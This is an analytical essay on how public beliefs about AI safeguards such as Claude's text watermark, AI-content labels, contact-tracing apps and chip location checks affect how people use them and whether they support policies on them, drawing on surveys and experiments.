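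How specific the replacement explanation is also matters. OpenAI attributed the odd spaces in ChatGPT's text to a quirk of training, which could have explained almost any pattern. The typesetting rule that forum readers recognized also explained where the spaces appeared, so it should be harder to dismiss.

The belief that watermarks covertly track users is harder to correct because it explains why a company would put a secret mark in its customers' text, and "we do not track you" offers no other explanation. A more useful reply might read: "European law requires AI text to be detectable by machine. Claude's watermark does this by using a secret key to influence some word choices. According to Anthropic, a match shows that Claude probably helped write the text, but doesn't identify the user."

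This reply also explains features that people found suspicious. A mark that disappeared when someone copied the text, or that any user could switch off, would do little to make AI text detectable. The law doesn't explain why the watermark applies worldwide, so the reply would also need to give Anthropic's reason. If it leaves out the awkward facts, readers will have to find their own explanations, and may easily conclude that the watermark is for tracking.

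But a company could comply with the legal duty and still give each customer a separate key, so the duty does not rule out tracking in the way that arson rules out an accident with gas cylinders. The reply explains why the watermark exists but does not show that this is its only use. It should reduce suspicion among people who inferred tracking only because they could think of no other purpose. It gives people who remember the hidden marker in Claude Code much less reason to change their minds.

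Researchers should be careful about calling a lasting fear of tracking a case of continued influence. The effect concerns claims that people have good reason to think false, and the only retraction of the tracking claim is a denial from the company under suspicion. The claim about hidden characters would be a much better first test because it is demonstrably false.

Such a test could copy the fire experiment. One group would read that an AI company marks its text with invisible characters, a second would read the same claim followed by a bare denial, and a third would read the claim, the denial and an explanation of how word choice carries the mark. A fourth group would read only that the text has a watermark. Everyone would then say what a writer should do before sending AI-assisted work to a client, and the researchers would count how many people advised removing hidden characters. The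 fourth group's answers would show how many people assume hidden characters from the word "watermark" alone, and comparing the second and third groups would show whether the explanation helps.

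## How beliefs about a safeguard affect its use

People can fear a safeguard so much that they avoid products that use it, or trust it so much that they treat a detector's verdict or a missing label as proof. A company notices lost customers fairly quickly. Too much trust is easier to overlook because it harms people outside the company, such as a student wrongly accused of cheating or a reader taken in by a false post. Researchers have mostly asked people what they would do or believe, and much less often recorded what they did.

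### What ChatGPT users told OpenAI

In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed people about detecting AI text. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the results from the Wall Street Journal, which had seen internal documents. In one survey, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69 percent expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

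These results are compatible, since someone can want to know whether a job application was written by AI and still not want a mark on their own writing. Respondents to the worldwide survey also considered a detection tool in general, while ChatGPT users had to imagine a change to a product they already used.

The survey question's mention of a rival also matters, because users lose little by leaving if they can switch to an equally good chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported only that nearly a third of users would be put off by a text detector. That share would probably have been lower if the question had said that every company would mark its text.

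Both surveys recorded only stated views, but they may have influenced what OpenAI did. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a person familiar with the project who said that releasing the watermark was "just a matter of pressing a button". Willison thinks the survey results are the main reason OpenAI didn't release it. OpenAI also gave a technical reason, that translating or rewriting a text could defeat the method. A company can decide not to use a safeguard because it expects to lose too many customers, even if it hasn't lost any.

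### Canceled Claude subscriptions

In August 2026, Claude's users faced almost the situation OpenAI had described, because Anthropic had announced a text watermark and ChatGPT's text had none. On August 14, Business Insider reported that dozens of people had said on X that they had canceled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), Business Insider's reporters spoke to four of them, and some shared their cancellation confirmations. One had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month.

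Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement. Both reports can be true. If a service had a million subscribers and 5 percent canceled in an ordinary month, it would have about 1,700 cancellations a day, and another 60 spread over three days would not stand out.

People were also announcing cancellations before the watermark. Fortune (2026) reported in April that users were leaving over Claude Code's poor performance, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that during the August dispute some people cited an unrelated newspaper article as a reason for canceling. A customer who had been unhappy since April might give the watermark as the reason in August because people were discussing it.

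Anthropic's statement is the only evidence about its customers as a whole, but it gave no figures and came only days after the news broke. It also covered only cancellations, so it would have missed people who kept paying but moved sensitive work to another chatbot, or who decided not to subscribe. OpenAI's users had said they would use ChatGPT "less", which could include all of these. The August evidence therefore makes a sudden loss of 30 percent of subscribers very unlikely, but it doesn't show that people kept using Claude as before.

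### Fears that a better explanation would not remove

Some people who canceled understood the watermark well enough. According to Subscription Insider, the customers Business Insider interviewed worried more about clients, employers and institutions that restrict AI use than about the watermark making Claude's writing worse. Gizmodo reports that some users admitted they didn't want clients or faculty who expected human work to find out that an AI wrote it.

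People who fear that a watermark will expose them understand its purpose, which is detection. Someone who secretly uses Claude for client work might be more likely to leave after hearing a clear explanation of the technology, so cancellations can't all be blamed on false rumors. Some regulators might even count that cancellation as a success, though not if the user switches to a model without a watermark.

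How realistic the fear is depends on who can run the detector. A university or news organization can apply to Anthropic's private preview, but a small business that hires a freelance writer generally can't. That business could instead use a detector that doesn't rely on a watermark and works on text from any chatbot, so leaving Claude over the watermark only partly protects the freelancer.

People who have done nothing dishonest can also have good reason to worry, because readers may think less of text once they learn that AI was involved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this with a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most such research. Half saw a text labeled as AI-generated, and half saw it without the label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

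*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which labels lowered trust in headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Participants had assumed that AI wrote the whole text. The paper also cites a similar study that found no significant effect. If the assumption is common, it matters for writers who use Claude only for editing, since a reader told that a text contains Claude's mark may think Claude wrote all of it.

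Germani and Spitale argue that watermark-based labels stigmatize legitimate uses of AI, and point out that nobody marks a historian's prose because a copy editor refined it. The comparison works for light editing but much less well for a book chapter that Claude drafted. Knowing more about how watermarks use word choice and secret keys would not settle which uses need a label, because people disagree about what a writer owes a reader.

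### Contact-tracing apps

Nobody has published a study that measures both what people believe about a text watermark and whether they keep using the product. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps are a useful comparison. Like watermarks, they worked invisibly, and many people suspected they were used for surveillance. There is also a public record of their downloads.

Germany's Corona-Warn-App used Bluetooth to exchange temporary codes with nearby phones. Someone who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their codes. Other phones with the app downloaded a list of these keys once a day and checked it against the codes they had stored. The app didn't need anyone's location, and the record of encounters stayed on the phone.

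Häring, Gerlitz and colleagues (*Never ever or no matter what*, 2021) surveyed 744 smartphone owners in Germany between May 30 and June 11, 2020, days before the release of the country's contact-tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App. Of the 657 who had heard of the app, 54.6 percent thought it would use location services, and only 43.5 percent knew it would use Bluetooth. Some who ticked both may have known that phones sometimes list Bluetooth as a location service. That is less likely to explain the answers of the 30 percent who ticked location services but not Bluetooth.

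People who falsely believed that the app tracked their location were more willing to install it. Häring and colleagues suggest that these people overestimated what the app could do. More than half of those who had heard of the app thought it would warn them when an infected person was nearby, which location tracking would help it do, and one participant looked forward to seeing who was infected so as to keep a distance.

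Other beliefs were associated with less willingness. People who thought the app threatened their privacy had about a quarter of the odds of giving a more favorable answer, after the researchers accounted for other factors (a log odds of −1.33, and e^−1.33 ≈ 0.26). People who wrongly thought the government would see them breaking quarantine were also less willing. Trust in the government had a stronger association, with people who fully trusted it having more than six times the odds of people who were neutral. The survey can't establish causation, since someone who had already rejected the app might then look for reasons.

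The technical error therefore mattered less than the consequences people expected from it. Two users might both believe that Claude's watermark consists of hidden characters, but only one might mind. A survey that counts false beliefs about a safeguard will not show how many people those beliefs drive away. Häring and colleagues cite an American survey of 2,000 people in which the number of wrong answers about a tracing app did not predict who intended to use it.

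Informing people about the app was also difficult. Häring and colleagues gave participants a short explanation that mentioned Bluetooth, then asked which technology the app would use. Of about 1,000 people, 262 answered incorrectly. The researchers had considered the question easy and wondered whether some people had understood the explanation but not believed it. They excluded everyone who answered incorrectly, so their final sample probably understood the app better than the public did.

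Half of the 744 participants said they would definitely or probably use the app. By late May 2021, Germans had downloaded it 28 million times, which the researchers estimate at about 46 percent of smartphone users. The closeness of the two figures doesn't show that people did what they had said. The downloads came from the whole country over almost a year, one person could download the app to several phones, and some people surely installed it and then switched Bluetooth off. The beliefs and the downloads came from different groups of people, so nobody can match a person's beliefs to whether they downloaded the app.

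Thomas, Michaleff and colleagues (2020), in *Concerns and Misconceptions About the Australian Government's COVIDSafe App*, came a little closer to measuring actual use by surveying people after their country's app was available. In May 2020, 37.3 percent of 1,500 Australian adults said they had downloaded it. The official count later passed 6 million, almost a quarter of the population. Children account for part of the gap, but the survey relied on self-reports, and some respondents may have claimed a download they never made.

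Of the 660 people who refused to download the app or were undecided, 25 percent gave privacy as their main reason and 24 percent gave technical problems, such as an old phone. The privacy group was 165 people, or 11 percent of the whole sample. If a perfect explanation had persuaded all of them, the share who had downloaded the app or meant to would have risen from 56 to 67 percent. That is a worthwhile gain, but most of the 660 would still have been unwilling or undecided. The calculation may slightly understate privacy's role, because the researchers recorded only the first reason each person gave.

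Thomas and colleagues also write that almost 50 percent of their participants wrongly thought the app would lead to their personal information being shared after the pandemic. But only about 30 percent agreed that it would. The other 20 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and may simply not have known. The researchers did not test whether the people who agreed were less likely to have downloaded the app.

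### Reassuring people about the wrong thing

A company might hope to win back frightened users by describing its safeguard more attractively. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) tested whether this works for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any member, usually by adding random noise. Differential privacy guarantees only that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any published result by no more than a set, small amount.

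How well differential privacy protects people's data depends heavily on where the noise is added. In the "local" version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so a hacker who breaks into the organization finds only noisy data. In the "central" version, the organization holds the real records and adds noise only to what it publishes, so hackers can steal those records and the police can demand them with a court order. Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic work, and most did not specify the version.

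In one study, 1,208 Americans imagined sharing their salary with a pay transparency project or their medical records with a research charity. Some were told nothing about privacy, and the others read one of six short descriptions of differential privacy, based on real ones. One description claimed that people incur "almost no risk by joining the dataset". It raised the odds that a person would think their data was safe from hackers by a factor of about 2.6. That belief would be right for a local system, which adds noise to data before it leaves a person's device, but wrong for a central one, which collects the raw data first. The same description could therefore mislead customers at some companies and accurately inform them at others.

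None of the six descriptions made people measurably more willing to share their data. A moderate effect is still possible, because the most promising description could plausibly have done anything from slightly lowering the odds of sharing to more than doubling them. But in a separate survey of 1,216 people, specific reassurance did make a difference. Among those who cared about hacking, people who learned that there was no risk of it had about three times the odds of agreeing to share as those who learned that the risk was high.

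Cummings and colleagues explain the contrast as a mismatch between the risks people worry about and the risks a description addresses. People's worries differ, and no single risk in the study mattered to much more than 60 percent of respondents. A sentence that makes someone feel safe from hackers doesn't help if she mainly fears that the charity will pass her records to another organization. An earlier study found that differential privacy made people more willing to share, but it used longer explanations and excluded anyone who twice failed to understand them. Both studies measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation.

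Anthropic's assurance about its watermark could likewise fail to address what some Claude users fear. The company says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, which would reassure someone who fears being traced through the text, if they believe it. It would not help a freelancer who fears losing a client for using AI. The assurance might also make people feel too safe if they forget that a company can search its stored conversations.

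### Trusting a detector

Too much confidence in a detector can do direct harm in schools, because a teacher can act against a particular student based on its result. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an after-the-fact detector would flag about 200 of 20,000 essays that students had written entirely by themselves. What happens to those students depends largely on whether their teachers treat a flag as proof or as a reason to ask for notes and earlier drafts, which could reveal the mistake.

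The 69 percent of ChatGPT users who expected false accusations in 2023 were right in at least a literal sense, because any detector that sometimes flags human writing will eventually flag an honest person's work if enough people use it. As the Journal reported the question, OpenAI did not ask how often this would happen, so the answers don't show whether users overestimated the risk.

Correctly flagging text as AI-generated can also lead people to judge the writer unfairly. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*, some OpenAI employees feared that a watermark would stigmatize non-native English speakers, who often use AI to help them write. A perfect detector would make this problem worse because it would flag every student who had asked ChatGPT to smooth out the grammar, and teachers who equate a flag with cheating would accuse more of them.

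People can also put too much faith in signed metadata. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that the C2PA standard is meant to show that content is authentic as well as to disclose AI use. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece for Time, Ziv (2026) warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine. For example, a camera's signature can show that a photograph of a flood came from that camera, but someone can still post the photograph with a caption that names the wrong city and year.

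### Trusting whatever has no label

When only some posts carry a warning, people tend to find the others more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. It was first found in research on fact-checkers' warnings, where people seem to assume that a post without one has passed a check. Explaining the labeling policy to participants does not remove the effect, according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). An AI label doesn't indicate whether a post is true, so its absence is an even weaker reason to believe the post.

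Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels have this side effect. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union a series of social media posts, each with an image, and asked whether the claim in each post was true. Both AI-generated and human-made images appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong.

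The coefficients of their statistical model imply roughly these chances that a typical participant would judge a typical post correctly:

| Image | Claim | Correct without labels | Correct with labels present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | 84% | 86% |
| AI-generated | True | 45% | 40% |
| Human-made | False | 72% | 68% |
| Human-made | True | 35% | 36% |

Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they also made people more suspicious of true claims with AI images and more inclined to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Only the change in the last row was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants seem to have taken a label to mean that the claim was false and the lack of one to mean that it was true.

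The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, using a standard formula from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts both at the same rate. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is very small and only just reached statistical significance, so the labels probably did little overall harm, but they did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

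People kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong. Participants who saw faulty labels were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than those who saw correct labels, but better at accepting true claims with AI images, as would be expected if they trusted some AI images just because the label was missing.

A little extra suspicion of labeled images may be reasonable outside the experiment. If people who spread false stories use AI images more than others, a label is weak evidence against a claim. The researchers had trouble finding true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they had to rewrite the captions of false ones. But those sites mostly examine suspicious posts, so this is little evidence about social media in general. Trusting false claims more when they appear beside real photographs is harder to defend, since people put misleading captions on real pictures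 long before generative AI.

Before the experiment, the same researchers discussed labels with 18 people in five groups. The participants doubted that labeling would work well, but they thought labels would help them spot AI images and avoid deception. Asking people whether they want a label is therefore a poor way to learn how it will affect their judgment.

The experiment recorded judgments in a survey and didn't measure what people do on a real platform. A change in belief doesn't always change even what people say they would do. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes research in which labeling posts as AI-generated reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels warning that a post might mislead were better at discouraging sharing.

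Ordinary readers do not yet see labels based on text watermarks. If a social network used a watermark detector to label posts, many AI posts, especially short ones, would go unlabeled. Readers who respond as Höltervennhoff's participants did would then give those posts some of the extra trust they give to human work.

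## How beliefs about a safeguard affect support for policy

A false belief about a safeguard may affect legislation as well as sales, because people who never use Claude can still support or oppose a law that requires watermarks. Political scientists have long tested whether correcting a false belief changes the policies people want, mostly on immigration, crime and welfare. These corrections usually change the belief, but they change policy views less often and by a smaller amount.

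### Why the effect shrinks

Suppose a voter dislikes text watermarks because she believes they identify users, and therefore opposes a law requiring them. A correction might change her belief but not her dislike, because she also distrusts AI companies. Or she might stop minding watermarks but still oppose the law, because she thinks the state should not regulate writing software.

A hypothetical case shows how much is lost along the way. Say 30 percent of the public holds the false belief, a correction persuades half of them, and giving up the belief raises support for the law by 10 percentage points among those persuaded. Total support then rises by

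0.30 × 0.50 × 10 = 1.5 points

This assumes that everyone with the false belief sees the correction. If only 40 percent do, the gain is 0.6 points. Either gain would decide a very close referendum but would hardly matter to a law that 80 percent of people already support.

Effects this small are also hard to detect. If about half the public supports the law, an experiment would need more than 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points. If researchers recruited only people with the false belief, the expected difference would be 5 points, and they would need about 1,600 people per group. A smaller study that finds no effect on policy views may have missed a real one.

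The effects of false beliefs on support can cancel out. Some people may support a marking law because they wrongly think a detector can prove who wrote a text. If 20 percent of the public believes that, and correcting half of them lowers support among those corrected by 10 points, total support falls by 1 point. If correcting an opposite error raises total support by 1.5 points, correcting both raises it by only half a point. Kuklinski and colleagues argue that widespread misinformation can make the public's collective preferences very different from what they would be if people were correctly informed. That can happen only if the errors mostly shift preferences in the same direction.

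### Whether facts change policy views

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, the political scientist Martin Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomized experiments to study the effect of facts that bear directly on a policy, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He concluded that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise hold. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect, so someone who follows politics closely could still be wrong about a fact that affects their view of a particular policy.

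Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimate the immigrant share of their country's population. The researchers told some respondents the true share, about 12 percent in most of the experiments, and then asked everyone about immigration. In one experiment, which Sides describes on the politics site Good Authority, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the figure and by 11 points among people who guessed before seeing it. Attitudes toward immigration did not consistently change.

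An earlier draft by Hopkins and colleagues reports erratic results from four of the experiments. Giving people the correct figure raised average support for restricting immigration by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in 2006 and lowered it by 0.29 in 2008. Someone who had seen only the 2008 experiment would have concluded that facts make people more welcoming. When the researchers combined two larger experiments from 2010, the increase was 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had overestimated the most did not respond differently from the rest.

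Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the attitude may cause the false estimate. Someone who already dislikes immigration would give a high number when asked, so correcting the number would not change the reason for the dislike. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, also found that correcting beliefs about how many Mexican immigrants use welfare had only a muted effect. They point to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people give up one argument and move to another.

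Fact-checks can also correct people's beliefs without changing their opinion of a politician. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, about 4,200 people read either an unrelated article or a news story about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising, with or without a fact-check citing official statistics. Among Trump supporters in one of the two samples, the fact-check lowered the average belief about crime from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a larger perceived increase. The average was still lower, at 3.65, when the article added that Trump's campaign chairman rejected the statistics and distrusted the FBI, which had supplied them. These supporters' opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

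The other experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate. A fact-check corrected the beliefs of participants, including Trump supporters, about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but no less likely to say they would vote for him.

Trump supporters in the crime experiment accepted the number in a fact-check but also rated its source, federal crime statistics, as less accurate afterward. Similarly, a company that corrects a rumor about its own watermark could convince people that the rumor is false but make them more suspicious of the company.

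Emily Thorson is more optimistic. For *The Invented State* (Thorson, 2024), she interviewed people about how government policies work, surveyed larger samples to see how common their mistakes were, and ran experiments in which only some people received corrections. More than half of survey respondents thought China owned most of the US national debt, when its share was around 10 percent. About a third blamed Social Security's financial trouble on misconduct, though the main cause is an aging population.

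In *The impact of policy misinformation* (Grossmann, 2024), a podcast interview, Thorson describes these people as reasoning from something familiar, so most of them need not have been lied to. They know that a household owes its debts to somebody outside it, so they assume the national debt is owed to another country, and they settle on China because it is in the news. Journalists often don't supply the missing facts. Fewer than half of the articles Thorson examined about Medicare and immigration policy explained anything about the existing policy. People who infer from the word "watermark" that the technology involves tracking are reasoning in the same way.

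Thorson found that people remembered her corrections up to a month later and often became more supportive of the policies once they knew how those policies worked. But she measured the changes in attitude soon after the correction, and told Grossmann she did not know whether they would last a month.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Nyhan and colleagues asked about a candidate whom voters had heard about constantly for more than a year, and one false claim is a small part of anyone's opinion of a candidate. Thorson and co-authors also found almost no effect when they tested corrections about politicians during the 2020 campaign. These results are weak evidence of how people judge a policy they have hardly thought about.

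Whether a correction changes someone's mind also depends on how relevant the fact is to her reasons. Someone who opposes immigration because she fears for her job has no particular reason to change her mind on learning that immigrants are 12 percent of the population and not 28. But learning that the government checks refugees' backgrounds takes away the main argument of someone who opposes admitting them because she thinks nobody does. In one experiment, *Misperceptions about Refugee Policy* (Abdelaaty and Thorson, 2022) compared explaining the admission process with correcting beliefs about outcomes, such as how many refugees receive welfare. Only explaining the process substantially increased support for refugees.

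That can't be the whole explanation, because the crime rate and the foreign aid budget are also numbers, and Gilens found that they mattered. A better rule may be that a fact changes a policy view when the view depends on that fact and the person has few other reasons for holding the view.

By that rule, corrections about watermarks should work fairly well on people who had never thought about them before August 2026, because most of these people have no party position to defend. Corrections should work much less well on people whose objection began with distrust of AI companies. Their belief in the tracking claim may result from that distrust, just as a high estimate of immigration may result from existing attitudes toward immigrants. Thorson expects corrections to change attitudes less on issues that politicians fight over, and AI regulation is becoming one.

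Her corrections also raised support partly because they revealed protections people hadn't known about. An accurate account of text watermarks would include some disappointing facts, such as how detectors miss many short passages, so better-informed people might support the marking duty less.

### What polls on AI rules measure

Americans broadly favor regulating AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, up from 69 percent in April 2025, and 13 percent said it was doing enough. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll that also offered "about the right amount" as an answer, 65 percent said the government had done too little, 26 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Among Republicans, 53 percent said too little, as did 77 percent of Democrats. In a Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered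 voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

Support is even higher for some specific rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,690 adults wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before release, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

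Many of the same people may doubt that regulation will work. Most Americans in a CBS News poll did not expect government policy to ensure that people use AI appropriately. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought that rules drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly for protecting the public. This may help explain why a safeguard can be unpopular even when its goal is popular. Someone who wants AI regulated can still assume, when a company announces a hidden mark in her text, that the mark serves the company.

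These answers don't show what people know about existing rules. Someone could answer "not enough" after comparing the law with its alternatives, or because they assume there is no law. Thorson notes that pollsters rarely ask about policies already in force, even though people can't properly judge a proposal without knowing what it would change. A European who tells a pollster in December 2026 that companies should have to mark AI text may not know that the law has required it since August. Her answer looks like a demand for a new rule, but she may want only what the law already requires.

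A more informative poll would first ask whether such a rule exists, then tell a random half of respondents the correct answer before asking everyone whether they support the rule. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much ignorance of the law affects it.

A University of Maryland survey instead showed people arguments for and against requiring AI programs that make important decisions, for example in hiring or health care, to pass a government test. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against the rules convincing, and 77 to 84 percent said the same of the arguments for them. At least 36 percent must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing (59 + 77 − 100). Majorities in both parties still favored regulation. These respondents saw drawbacks and accepted them, which a "too little or too much" question cannot show.

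### Prison and a "kill switch" in California

A claim about a bill can be partly true one month and false a few months later if the bill is still changing. California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Opponents warned that it would send developers to prison and impose a "kill switch" that would make open models impossible.

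The prison claim had some basis, because early versions of the bill required developers to certify certain facts to the state under penalty of perjury, which in California can mean up to four years in prison. But perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so a developer who failed to foresee how someone would misuse a model would not have committed it, contrary to what some opponents suggested. They replied that developers would have had to vouch for systems whose behavior nobody can fully predict, and might fear that a prosecutor would take an honest mistake for a lie. In August 2024 Wiener agreed to amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, which made the prison claim false.

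"Kill switch" was a loaded name for a real requirement in the bill, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The dispute was over which copies of a model the requirement covered. A developer cannot turn off copies of an open model that other people run. The early text could be read as requiring this, which would have amounted to a ban on releasing the largest open models. Later amendments limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. Supporters of open models still had a reason to object, because a developer might be sued for harm that someone else caused with a modified copy.

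The bill had changed by September, so an opponent who repeated then what he had read in the spring would have been spreading false claims, even though no one had misled him. A fact-check of a pending bill is therefore of little use unless it gives the date of the version it describes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. A governor who understood the bill could have made the same objection, so the veto is weak evidence that the false claims defeated it. Those claims may still have influenced lawmakers or donors who never explained their positions.

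### Location checks in AI chips

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip these chips with a mechanism that helps detect whether they have been diverted. Critics call this tracking, and some call it a back door.

The Chip Security Act is about tracking chips, not the people who use them. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, but not chips that stay in the United States. Nor does the bill require electronic tracking. Location signals are one of about four options, which also include on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. The claim that the bill puts a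 beacon in every AI chip is therefore false, but the department could require one in exported chips.

One proposed location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Someone can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

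Whether such a check would be a back door depends on its design. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should contain no back doors or kill switches, since hackers could find and exploit any hidden control. It also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because Chinese regulators had questioned it about alleged back doors a few days earlier. Supporters of the bill reply that reporting a location gives nobody control over the chip, which is true of the timing check. But any new software that answers outside messages can contain flaws, and the bill's definition allows many designs. Nobody can show whether the back door claim is true until the Commerce Department chooses one.

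The two sides also disagree about whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Even if he remembers the conversation correctly, the association could be right about some of the difficulties, because determined smugglers may still defeat a feature that engineers can build.

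Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training and did not research the bill deeply, points out that it calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. As with Claude's watermark, people object both that the safeguard is too intrusive and that it is too easy to evade. Both objections could be sound here, since the first concerns electronic checks and the second concerns audits.

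In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, to its annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

### Objections that do not depend on an error

Some of the best-informed critics of the EU's marking duty share few of the August misconceptions. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) writes that people are right to be upset about Claude's watermark, "but for the wrong reasons, aimed at the wrong target." He has no sympathy for users who fear getting caught cheating. He has little for those who complain that the watermark worsens word choices because, he argues, people who let an AI write for them have already given up some of those choices.

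Masnick's own objection is to the law. He says European lawmakers feared that deepfakes would fool the public, and that this threat has mostly not materialized. However, many people are hostile to any use of AI, and a watermark shows them only whether a writer used it, when the important question is how. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he expects people like him to be accused of cheating. He also blames Anthropic for marking text that Claude only cleaned up or translated, and suspects that the company could have limited the watermark to Europe.

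Others could dispute some of the facts behind this argument. Masnick writes that hostile readers have "been handed a detector", but most of them cannot use Anthropic's, and after-the-fact detectors already let them make the same accusations. Whether deepfakes are a minor problem also depends partly on whether fraud and sexual images are counted along with political fakes. His worry about honest writers still holds, because even a correct flag can lead to an unfair accusation.

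His description of the technology is also slightly imprecise, because it suggests that a watermark must change how often a model uses certain words overall. Correcting this would not affect his argument.

Organizations have raised other objections that don't rest on a misunderstanding. In June 2026, European broadcasters complained that the Commission's draft guidelines defined "deepfake" so broadly that trusted news programs would be covered in AI labels (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026). The broadcasters have a commercial interest in avoiding labels, but experiments in which labels lowered trust in true headlines give their worry some support. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) says the EU's Code of Practice answers several open questions sensibly but criticizes the broader approach,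 noting that deepfakes, scams and content moderation each pose a different problem.

In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) accept watermarks but reject their usual purpose, which is to judge whether a particular document is AI-generated. They argue that watermarks are poor at this and much better for measuring how much AI content circulates on a platform. They compare this to testing a city's wastewater for a disease without testing each resident. Their objection is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the technology, since Thickstun helped design one of the text watermarks that researchers have tested most.

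The arithmetic supports them. If a detector flags a share q of all texts, and t and f are its true-positive and false-positive rates, then the share of texts that carry the mark is about

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

A detector might catch 56 percent of marked texts and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. If it flags 6.5 percent of the posts on a large website, about 10 percent of the posts are marked (0.055 / 0.55). The detector would miss nearly half of the marked posts and falsely flag some human ones, but the estimate for the whole site could still be accurate if the error rates held for that site's posts, and nobody would need to accuse an individual writer. The estimate would not count AI text that never had a mark.

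A person could oppose using watermarks to investigate students but support using them to measure AI text on a news site, without believing anything different about how watermarks work. Pollsters who ask only whether AI companies should watermark text would have to record that person as simply for or against. Pollsters could learn more by asking opponents whether they would change their minds if an independent auditor confirmed that the watermark didn't identify anyone. Those who said yes would have a concern that evidence might settle, while the others would want a different law.

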